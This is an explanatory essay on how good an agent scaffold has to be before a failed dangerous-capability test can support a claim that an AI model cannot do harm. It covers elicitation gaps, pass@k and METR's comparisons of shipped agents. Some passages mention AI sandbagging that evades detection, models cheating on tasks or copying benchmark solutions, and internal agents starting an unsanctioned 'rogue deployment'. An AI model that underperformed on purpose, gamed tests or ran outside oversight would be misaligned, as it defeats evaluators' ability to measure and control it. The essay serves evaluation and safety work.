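# Reference standards for agent scaffolds in claims that an AI model lacks dangerous capabilities

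## What a failed test shows, and why the scaffold matters

Before releasing their most capable models, AI developers run dangerous capability evaluations, which test for abilities such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), these evaluations measure a system on proxy tasks, which stand in for the harm itself, to judge whether the system is near a threshold at which severe harm becomes possible. The usual proxy for hacking is a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, in which the contestant has to find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system.

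Evaluations rarely test a model alone. A language model takes in text and puts out text, so to edit a file or probe a server it needs software that carries out what it writes and returns the result. That software is the scaffold (many authors call it a harness), and a model together with its scaffold is an agent. When an agent fails a CTF task, the fault may lie with the model or with the scaffold, and an evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. This matters most when a developer wants to cite the failure as a reason to think the model is safe. A reference standard sets how good the scaffold must be for a failure to count as such a reason, by specifying a class of agents that the evaluator's agent has to match.

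### The inability argument

To justify a release, a developer can write a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. The simplest argument about a model, called the inability argument, is that it cannot do the harmful thing even if nobody tries to stop it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the example that a diamond is safe without a lock if the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk.

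Their outline has six premises: (1) a red team (a group that plays the attacker) has worked out how users or the AI itself could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restrained them; (2) the red team has designed proxy tasks that any system capable of carrying out those strategies would pass; (3) the system fails these tasks, even after fine-tuning (further training, here on examples of the task done well); (4) fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has; (5) the system will stay incapable throughout its deployment; and (6) the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the AI at finding harmful strategies.

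Scaffolds matter because a red team must be competitive with users, who can wrap the model in their own software. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task. Fine-tuning does not solve this problem, since a failure after fine-tuning is strong evidence only about the strategies in the training examples. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer either show a safety margin so large that progress in scaffolds is unlikely to make the model dangerous, or monitor that progress and withdraw the model if necessary. The second option works only as long as the model's weights are secure.

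*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to hacking and lays it out as a tree of numbered claims. The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The risk models below it each combine a kind of attacker, a method and a target. The main example is a technical non-expert who uses the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks serve as proxies for that risk model, and the test results are at the bottom of the tree.

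Claim C7.x in the tree covers elicitation, the work done after training to bring out a model's best performance. The claim is that the evaluation drew out the model's capabilities as fully as the risk model requires. It sits beside the claim that reports the score. If C7.x is false, the score still shows how one agent performed, but the claims higher in the tree lose their support.

C7.x in turn rests on two claims. C8.1 rules out prosaic underelicitation, in which the evaluators did not try hard enough, and C8.2 rules out sandbagging, in which the system underperforms on purpose. A better scaffold helps with prosaic underelicitation but may do nothing about sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues from a formal model that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot detect exact imitation of a weaker model, however hard the evaluator tries.

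According to Goemans and colleagues, how much effort C8.1 demands depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough if the attacker is unsophisticated. State-of-the-art elicitation is at the demanding end. Evaluators revise prompts, fine-tuning and scaffold against a development set of tasks until further work brings little improvement and they see no more spurious failures. A spurious failure comes from a bug, a refusal or poor tooling that a small, general fix would remove. Goemans and colleagues also note that some doubt remains because some actors have an incentive to keep their improvements secret, so evaluators never see the whole state of the art. The template therefore leaves room for a reference standard but does not specify a particular class of agents.

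### What a scaffold contains

The core of a scaffold is a loop. The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), for example, sets up the instructions and tools, assembles the conversation so far, calls the model, and checks whether the output is a final answer or a tool request. If it is a tool request, the scaffold runs the tool and collects the result. It then compresses the accumulated text if that text exceeds a size limit, and repeats the loop.

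Prompts are the standing instructions, which cover the agent's role, how to use each tool, facts about the machine, and rules of conduct. Tools are the actions the agent can take, such as reading files, running shell commands, or searching the web. *Beyond the Model* (2026) points out that the tool interface determines how much of the material the model can observe. An agent whose only tool opens text files will fail to find a flaw in a compiled program, however good its model is at analyzing such programs.

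Context management decides which text goes back to the model at each step. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and every action adds more. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) counts both context management and the loop as essential to any scaffold, because useful information gets lost in a long history and the model's work suffers. Retries run a failed step or a whole attempt again. Sub-agents take over parts of the job, such as locating a bug or checking a repair, which can help break up the task but adds coordination overhead.

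Scaffold designs vary widely. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds for programming. They had from 0 to 37 tools each and, between them, used seven ways of shortening the context. Seven of the 13 relied mainly on the ReAct loop described below, while others followed a fixed pipeline or searched a tree of possible actions. Agentless, one of the 13, by default has the model write 20 candidate repairs independently and chooses among them by majority vote. Rombaut ran no performance tests, so the survey doesn't show how much these choices affect a score.

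Writers also differ in how they use "scaffolding" and "harness". *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the assembly of the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for what runs afterwards. For testing, one word can cover both, since a fault in either can spoil a run.

The simplest common scaffold is the ReAct loop, named after the paper *ReAct* (2022). The model reasons, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. The reasoning only adds to the text the model works from; it changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. According to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), the loop ends when the model issues a "finish" action with its answer or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

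In one harmless task, an agent has to name a shop's best sales month from a folder of sales records, with one file for each month. The scaffold sends the model the task and a description of its one tool, a command line. The model writes a thought (it should first see what the folder contains) and an action (list the files). The scaffold runs the command and appends the twelve file names. The model then writes the thought that a short script could add up each file, along with the script. The script stops with an error because one file separates its columns with semicolons instead of commas. The scaffold appends the error message. The model writes a thought about the semicolons and a corrected script, which returns twelve totals, with August the highest. The model then issues the finish action with the answer "August".

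That run took four actions. If the scaffold had allowed only two, or had cut off the error message before the part about the semicolons, the agent might well have failed, and the score sheet would have made it look as if the model could not find the largest of twelve numbers.

### The logical problem

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success on a test sets a lower bound on what a system can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because further scaffolding or training might turn it into a success. They cite a case in which a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71% on one class of hacking problem. Mahran says it is commonly recognized in the field that tests are one-sided in this way.

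Some notation makes it easier to see what would have to be true for a failure to count. Let s(m, h, b) be the success rate of model m in scaffold h with budget b, where the budget covers time, money and attempts. Let E be the set of scaffolds that the evaluator tried, and A the set that the relevant actors could use, the relevant actors being whoever might do the harm. Let T be the score at which the model counts as dangerous. Then:

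- The evaluator observes O, the maximum of s(m, h, b) over the scaffolds in E, at the evaluator's budget.
- The inability argument concerns R, the maximum of s(m, h, b) over the scaffolds in A, at the actors' budget.
- The elicitation gap is R − O.

If O is above T, and the actors could get a scaffold and a budget as good as the evaluator's, then R is also above T, at least for the tasks in the test. If O is below T, the result alone doesn't show whether R is below T too. The failure supports the inability argument only when the gap between R and O is smaller than the margin of safety, T − O.

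A developer can therefore work on narrowing the gap between the test score and the ceiling of the system's capabilities, or on estimating it. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) assume either that elicitation gets close to the ceiling or that the evaluators know how to extrapolate to it from the score. Buhl and colleagues take the second approach in a sketch of a safety case. They include a buffer for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and call for a new safety case once progress has used the buffer up.

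Evaluators can also get more out of a model than attackers can. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators may have a version of the model without safety training, or the means to fine-tune it, when attackers have neither. A failure under those conditions is much better evidence that the model lacks the capability. But the advantage lasts only while the weights stay secret, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators could match a nation state in any case.

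Small shortfalls in a test setup can add up to a large gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, illustrates this with a setup that falls short in nine ways (the scaffold, the tools and so on). If each shortfall alone would leave 95% of the achievable performance, all nine together would leave 63%. At 90% each, they would leave 39%. The calculation treats the nine as independent, which the paper describes as a simplification, since in practice a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

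The choice of scaffold can change a test's verdict, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a developer has promised to raise an alarm once a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks. Suppose also that three scaffolds exist and that the scores have no sampling noise.

| Best scaffold that the evaluator tried (invented figures) | Score | Margin below 20% | Gap to the best of the three | Verdict |
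|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct loop | 12% | 8 points | 15 points | No alarm |
| Better tools and context management | 18% | 2 points | 9 points | No alarm |
| The same, with sub-agents | 27% | None | None | Alarm |

The model is the same in every row. Whether 18% is misleading depends on who might attack. If nobody who would misuse the model could build or obtain the scaffold with sub-agents, 18% is the right figure and the evaluator is right not to flag the model. But if such a person could download the scaffold in an afternoon, the evaluator has cleared a model that should have been flagged.

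### Repeated attempts

The budget b, which includes the number of attempts, can also change a score. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 65% for p = 0.1 and k = 10. An agent that looks poor on one attempt may therefore be quite useful to an attacker who can make ten attempts, if the attacker can tell which one worked.

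Evaluators do not know p and must estimate it. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows by simulation that the naive method, putting the observed success rate into the formula, gives a biased answer. The standard estimator, set out in *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), takes n recorded attempts, of which c succeeded, and computes the chance that k of them picked at random include a success: 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. With 20 attempts and 2 successes, it gives 76% for k = 10, while the naive method gives 65%. The naive method is too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises, and this error is unsafe in an inability argument because it understates the model's chance of success.

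The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, and it applies to only one task at a time. Suppose a model always solves one of ten tasks and never solves the other nine. Its average score is 10% and stays at 10% after ten attempts, rather than rising to the 65% the formula would give. Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker, since a person who reads the failed attempts and rewrites the prompt will probably do better than one who reruns the same prompt. But a real target may lock the intruder out after the first mistake.

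Some harms require more than one success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) contrasts pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with the chance that all k succeed, which is p^k if each attempt succeeds with probability p. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten will succeed ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

An attacker can also spread attempts over several scaffolds. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) defines a version of pass@k as the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds when each run uses a different agent. If the 12%, 18% and 27% in the invented example were success rates on a single task, and the runs were independent, trying each scaffold once would produce at least one success 47% of the time. So the best single scaffold's success rate is not strictly an upper limit, unless trying all three counts as another scaffold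 with a bigger budget.

### Three candidate standards

The argument now depends on which scaffolds belong in A, and there are three main proposals. The first is the best public open-source agents, whose code anyone can download and run. The second is the developer's own agents, which include the shipped agents that it sells or gives away with its models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and any better ones that it keeps for internal use. The third is whatever the strongest plausible attacker could build, whether or not anyone has built it yet. The classes overlap somewhat. For example, Rombaut could include OpenAI's Codex CLI among the open-source scaffolds but not Claude Code, because Anthropic had not published its source code. A single policy can also draw on more than one class. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*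 (2025), refers both to what an adversary could extract from a model and to the "best presently-available scaffolds".

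## The case for matching the best public open-source agents

Anyone with access to a model can download a public scaffold and run the model in it. In the notation above, every public scaffold belongs to A, the set of scaffolds that the relevant actors could use, so R is at least as high as the best score that a public scaffold gets at those actors' budget. If the evaluator's scaffold does worse, the elicitation gap is at least as large as the shortfall, and any outsider with some money for model calls can demonstrate the shortfall. The best public agents are therefore a minimum standard for a test, but R may be higher than their scores, so an evaluator who matches them still needs a safety margin for scaffolds that the public hasn't seen.

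Public code also lets outsiders rerun a test. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out on a command line, shows the command for repeating a run. Running Claude Opus 4.6, ForgeCode scored 81.8% on version 2.0 of the benchmark, the highest score for that model. *Meta-Harness* (2026), a paper on searching for better scaffolds automatically, reports failing to reproduce that score from the published code alone. Nobody could have tried this if ForgeCode had published no code. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes several runs in which ForgeCode's agent downloaded a task's solution from the internet and copied it into its own instructions. The benchmark's team changed the scores for those runs to zero. These runs may be unrelated to the failure to reproduce the score.

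A common public scaffold makes it easier to compare laboratories, and models over time. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a leaderboard run by an evaluation company, 72 of the 76 entries use the same open scaffold, Terminus 2. Their scores range from 10.86% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 87.64% for Claude Opus 5.5. Because the scaffold is fixed, those differences come from the models or from how well each model suits Terminus 2.

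### The main frameworks in 2026

SWE-agent, from researchers at Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, extends a ReAct loop with custom shell commands for searching and editing code, which its designers call an agent-computer interface. The same team later released mini-SWE-agent, which removes nearly all of this. As *ProgramBench* (2026) describes it, the model issues one shell command per turn and the scaffold executes it, with no hand-made tools or prompts that might favour a particular model. Even this simple scaffold involves design choices that can affect a score. By default, it stops any command after 30 seconds. *ProgramBench* raised the limit to three minutes, and a model can get around it by starting a job in the background and checking the output file later.

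Current benchmarks tend to use mini-SWE-agent, the smaller version of SWE-agent. *CrossSWE* (2026) ran GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three other models in version 2.4.6, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used the same release.

OpenHands, from All Hands AI, also runs a ReAct loop. It records the agent's history as a log of events, runs the agent's commands inside a container, and lets one agent delegate work to another. Rombaut found that it was under active development in early 2026 and had about 70,000 GitHub stars, compared with 4,000 for mini-SWE-agent. But popularity is a poor guide to performance. *Meta-Harness* quotes Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard results in which Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.9% with OpenHands and 29.8% with mini-SWE-agent.

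Inspect is a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for building and running evaluations, and its companion package supplies default agents for common benchmarks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) describes the default agent for GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that call for web browsing and file reading. This agent is a ReAct loop with a shell, a Python interpreter and a web browser that keeps its state between steps. Evaluators can replace it with their own design, as Starace did twice, so saying that a test "used Inspect" doesn't identify the scaffold.

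The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares agents on accuracy and cost across several benchmarks. According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, its generalist agent takes every action, including web searches, by writing and running Python. This makes one scaffold usable for almost any task, but it can perform very badly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, at its low reasoning setting, solved 54% of 50 software-repair tasks with SWE-agent and 6% with the generalist agent. Both scaffolds were public, and an evaluator who had chosen the generalist would have understated the model's ability by a factor of nine.

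Other open-source scaffolds have outperformed these well-known frameworks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Haiku 4.5 did better with Terminus-KIRA (33.7%) and Goose (35.5%) than with either OpenHands or mini-SWE-agent. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well an agent can improve another agent's scaffold. With Claude Opus 5, OpenCode, the open-source scaffold with the most GitHub stars in Rombaut's survey, achieved a larger average gain than Claude Code on four tasks, although the ranges across repeated runs overlapped on three of them. On the one task that also included mini-SWE-agent and Goose, OpenCode beat both.

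### How to decide which agent is best

A comparison of scaffolds has to hold the model constant. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* reports a 30-point gap between closed and open agents, with Codex running GPT-5.5 at 82.0% and OpenHands running Claude Opus 4.5 at 51.9%. Because the models differ, the gap is weak evidence about the scaffolds. Codex's command-line version is also open source.

Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard avoids this problem by listing the scaffold, model and date in separate columns, so readers can compare scaffolds on a single model. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page covers the same benchmark but lists only the best scaffold result for each model, which hides the spread. The table below shows how much recent scores for a single model vary between scaffolds. Each Terminal-Bench 2.1 row compares only two scaffolds, and the rows from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* come from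 a set of 14 representative pairs.

| Model | Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2, 36.9% | Codex CLI, 66.1% | 29.2 | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2, 54.8% | Codex CLI, 77.3% | 22.5 | Snorkel AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Gemini CLI, 66.3% | Terminus 2, 74.4% | 8.1 | Terminal-Bench |
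| GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2, 78.2% | Codex CLI, 83.4% | 5.2 | Terminal-Bench |
| Claude Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2, 80.4% | Claude Code, 83.1% | 2.7 | Terminal-Bench |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Pi, 84.1% | OpenCode, 91.6% | 7.5 | Dan and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Pi, 96.0% | OpenCode, 97.7% | 1.7 | Dan and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | mini-SWE-agent, 95.6% | Pi, 96.6% | 0.9 (before rounding) | Dan and colleagues |

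Success rates on SWE-Bench Pro V2 differ little between scaffolds because the benchmark is near its ceiling. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three public scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in success, against 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. A scaffold can't add much when the model already solves 96% of the tasks. On the 51 hardest tasks, the model Inkling solved 21 (41%) with the Pi scaffold and 32 (63%) with OpenCode. Evaluators choosing between scaffolds should therefore use tasks that the model sometimes fails.

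Small differences on a leaderboard may also be noise, so a leaderboard can often identify a group of leading agents but not the single best one. On Claude Fable 5, the error ranges for Claude Code and Terminus 2 overlap, while on GPT-5.5, those for Codex CLI and Terminus 2 do not.

Settings can even reverse the ranking of two scaffolds. On the official leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% with Codex CLI, five points higher than with Terminus 2. But Vals AI measured 57.3% with Codex and 76.4% with Terminus 2 on the same version of the benchmark. Differences in software versions, reasoning settings or time limits could explain the reversal. Whatever the cause, a standard that named only "Codex" would leave room for a 26-point difference in the same model's score.

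Faulty tasks can do the same. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1. Some relied on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too little time or memory for a valid solution, and some had instructions that did not match the tests. After the repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 58.0% to 70.1% with Claude Code but only from 62.9% to 63.8% with Terminus 2, so Claude Code overtook Terminus 2 for that model. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that the ranking of 19 agents nevertheless stayed almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.958). A ranking that mixes strong and weak models can stay stable even when two scaffolds for one model trade places. An evaluator choosing a scaffold needs to know the order for a single model, so the overall correlation offers little reassurance.

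Evaluators need to date their choice of scaffold because benchmarks change between versions. Under Terminal-Bench's current numbering, users must rerun the agents when the first number changes and regrade the saved work when the second changes, but old scores still hold when only the third changes. Version 4.0 dropped eight tasks, two of them because solutions had become public. The newer versions are less useful for choosing a scaffold, since the published chart for Terminal-Bench 3.0 pairs each model with just one, usually the developer's own. An unreleased model won't appear on any leaderboard. The evaluator can use a leaderboard to draw up a shortlist of scaffolds but will have to run the final comparison privately.

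A workable procedure might look like this:

1. List the leading public scaffolds whose published code reproduces their published scores, including any made for the dangerous domain.
2. Run the model under test in each of them, with the same budget, on development tasks that resemble the dangerous ones but are not part of the final test.
3. Take the best scaffold into the final test, or the best few if the scores are too close to separate.
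4. Publish the version, the settings and the date, and repeat the comparison when a better scaffold appears.

Step 4 takes more work than it seems. Dan and colleagues had to patch some of the test machines before they could install Pi and OpenCode on them. Starace notes that users can't pin a preview version of Gemini to a fixed snapshot, so an outsider with the right scaffold may still test a slightly different model.

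### An early measurement of the gap

Researchers have known for some time that public scaffolds perform very differently. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) ran 17 models in one simple scaffold. It had a shell, a Python interpreter and a file editor, stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and deleted the oldest messages when the context filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in this scaffold, and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use the same model. The paper called these conditions low and high elicitation. It forecast that by January 2026 frontier models would reach 54% under low elicitation and 87% under high elicitation.

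The 29-point gap was measured on an earlier generation of models, using SWE-bench Verified. Dan and colleagues note that frontier systems have since saturated that benchmark and that evaluators can hardly rule out that models saw its older problems in training. The comparison also mixes several effects. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the top scaffolds typically gave the model more tools or more computation, and often built in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and retrying. More computation would probably help on other tasks too, but a prompt for isolating a software bug might not.

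### Objections and replies

Leaderboards reward high scores on a fixed, public list of tasks, so the leading agents may be overfitted to that list. Some entrants have cheated. Terminal-Bench removed the agents OB-1, because its program contained encrypted solutions, and Pilot, because its setup included the benchmark's tests. Pilot's makers said this was an accident. Terminal-Bench now requires a full record of every successful attempt and uses an automated judge to look for loopholes.

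Honest tuning is harder to police. *Meta-Harness* searched for a scaffold on the same 89 tasks it used for its final score, and defends this as standard practice on a benchmark too small to split. In an inability argument, a scaffold that ranks high because it overfits the benchmark will do worse on the dangerous tasks than its rank suggests, so the evaluator will report too low a score.

Tuning the scaffold on separate development tasks avoids much of this problem. In another experiment in *Meta-Harness*, the search used 250 mathematics problems to tune a scaffold that looks up worked examples. On 200 unseen problems, the tuned scaffold raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. So tuning can carry over to new problems and models, at least when the problems are of the same kind.

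It's less clear that a coding agent is the right choice for a dangerous domain. For Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores of 55% under low elicitation and 66% under high, a much smaller gap than for software repair. They thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into eliciting performance on Cybench. If so, the best public agent is a less demanding standard in hacking than in programming.

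Public programming agents are a relevant standard for hacking evaluations partly because hacking and programming share many tools, such as the shell and the file editor. There are also specialised public agents like EnIGMA, a version of SWE-agent adapted for CTF tasks. I would not extend this argument to biology, where a high rank on a programming leaderboard is weak evidence that a scaffold works well. The standard seems most useful where many people compete openly on similar tasks.

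The best scaffold also differs from model to model. Starace ran five models on GAIA in three scaffolds: Inspect's default ReAct agent, a design with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and one that writes a plan before acting on it. On the harder questions, the three-role design beat ReAct for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini did best with the plan-first design. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 points when Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software bug, and 14 points when those runs counted as failures. The ReAct agent had somewhat different tools, which may account for part of the gap.

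Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result to find a system's maximum capability, and using the scaffold that people will deploy to predict typical performance. An inability argument should aim to find the maximum. Taking the highest of several noisy scores will slightly overstate it, but overstating a dangerous capability is safer than understating it.

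This reply gives up some of the comparability that made public scaffolds attractive. If each model runs in whatever scaffold suits it best, a rise in scores from one year to the next may come from the model or from the scaffold. An evaluator can solve this by reporting two scores, one from a fixed plain scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparison and one from the best scaffold on the shortlist for the safety case. The extra run probably costs little compared with the rest of the evaluation.

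Finally, private agents may be better than anything public. On the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, the closed-source Claude Code beat the open-source Terminus 2 by 2.7 to 4.3 points for three Claude models. This modest lead may overstate the advantage of closed code, since another open scaffold might do better than Terminus 2 with those models. Such comparisons also can't include agents that nobody outside a company or a criminal group has seen.

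People can also improve a public agent without telling anyone. *Meta-Harness* describes an automatic search that started from two open scaffolds, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA, and reports that a search takes a few hours. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the resulting scaffold beat Terminus-KIRA by 1.7 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and by 3.9 points with Haiku 4.5. Those gains may be inflated, since the search and the final score used the same tasks. But they suggest that users can improve on the best public agent, so an evaluator who tests only with that agent should leave a margin at least large enough to cover the gains from a few hours of tuning.

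## The case for matching the developer's own agents

Customers can use a scaffold without having its source code. Anyone who can buy access to a new Claude or GPT model can usually run it in Claude Code or Codex on the day of release. The shipped agent therefore belongs to A and sets a minimum standard, just as the best public agents do. The case for the shipped agent is a little stronger, because even people who would never look for an open-source scaffold get it with the model.

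A developer is also in a poor position to claim that a model lacks a capability if it tested the model in a weaker agent than the one it sells. On its safety page for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that two versions of the model, Sol and Terra, found vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits in testing but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help. Customers can run GPT-5.6 in Codex, so if the test agent was weaker than Codex, these failures don't show that an attacker using Codex would fail too.

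In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that a generic scaffold had made Sol look much weaker than it was. It advised people who compare models to rely on tests that use OpenAI's settings from ChatGPT and Codex, since these best match real-world use. That advice applies equally well to hacking tests. A developer that says generic scaffolds understate its model's skill at puzzle games can hardly rely on one to show that the model can't hack.

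The model may also have learned to work inside the developer's scaffold, which this section calls co-training. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds, to train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude, and that outsiders can't easily copy this combination. They call this speculation and say that their data can't show whether Anthropic already benefits. OpenAI is more definite about its own models. It trains them to reason privately before they act, keeps that reasoning in the conversation, and summarises the conversation when it grows too long. ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. A scaffold that discards the reasoning therefore runs the model in conditions it wasn't trained for.

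### Coding agents, computer-use agents and internal agents

Released coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex work mainly through files and a command line, so they are the natural comparison for tests of hacking and programming. Released computer-use agents, which view a screen and operate a mouse and keyboard, matter more for harms carried out through ordinary websites and office programs, such as fraud.

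A developer may offer the same model in several modes. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 as a single model and 91.9 in OpenAI's "ultra mode", which hands parts of the work to sub-agents. An evaluator who wants to match the developer's agents should match the strongest mode that customers can get.

Developers also have unreleased agents, which matter most for claims about automated AI research because the harm could begin inside the company. The relevant actors are then the developer's own staff, and perhaps the model itself, so A has to include whatever tools they have. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 partly for its potential to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It noted that this risk can arise before any public release.

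Outside evaluators know little about internal agents beyond what the developer tells them. For the November assessment, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool "known to drastically improve performance". METR did not verify this. The assurance also did not cover tools that help moderately or tools that nobody at OpenAI had tried on similar tasks.

Seven months later, OpenAI gave METR (2026) a guide to setting up Codex for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and above 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It still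 concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, relying instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR also believes that a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the choice of scaffold may have contributed to the cheating.

METR had closer access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and described how they used AI internally. METR judged that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. The second part is an inability claim, and an evaluator would need the company's scaffolds as well as its models to test it fully.

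### METR's comparison of shipped agents with its own

METR makes most of its time-horizon measurements with two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Some readers have doubted the results because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into making Claude Code and Codex good at software engineering. In February 2026, METR published a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, on the same suite of tasks. Preliminary measurements suggested that each model does better in the METR scaffold used for it than in the other one.

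Before each action, Triframe has an advisor sub-agent work out a strategy. Several actor sub-agents then propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. Triframe carries out the highest-rated action and repeats the procedure. METR built it for OpenAI's o1-preview and considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

Codex is simpler than Triframe. It runs one action after another, much like ReAct, but has a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but it can start sub-agents to search code or plan the next steps. Both give the model far more elaborate instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

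METR made two small changes to the shipped agents: it added messages telling the model how many tokens it had left, and it retried requests that timed out. METR left out the token messages for one of the 69 task families in the largest part of the suite because of a scoring problem. After the runs, METR looked for tasks on which a shipped agent had done much worse than METR's own scaffold and checked the transcripts for technical faults. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. METR also screened every run for cheating.

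METR compared the time horizons using a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results, with replacement, and recalculates the time horizons in each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they ran in. METR worried that the shipped agents might need more, so it plotted how each agent's time horizon grew with the tokens it used. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly flattened, and METR ran that agent again with 32 million tokens. The preliminary result barely changed, so the smaller budget probably did not limit Claude Code's performance.

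The transcripts showed some recurring mistakes. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a short report to a nonexistent user, offering further work such as saving the changes. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, discovered at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, Opus 4.5 used up most of the queries with a script that never printed the answers.

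The comparison lists several limits besides the token budget. The software that connected Claude Code and Codex to METR's tasks was still rough, and prompts that discouraged the agents from giving up early might have improved their results moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5, might also use the Codex scaffold much better than GPT-5 does, although the comparison's author doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. Even that generous allowance would equal only about half a year of progress in models, since METR has estimated that time horizons double every four to seven months.

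Earlier checks had similar results. METR tried Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and saw no major improvement. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold. The two sets of tasks were not identical, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

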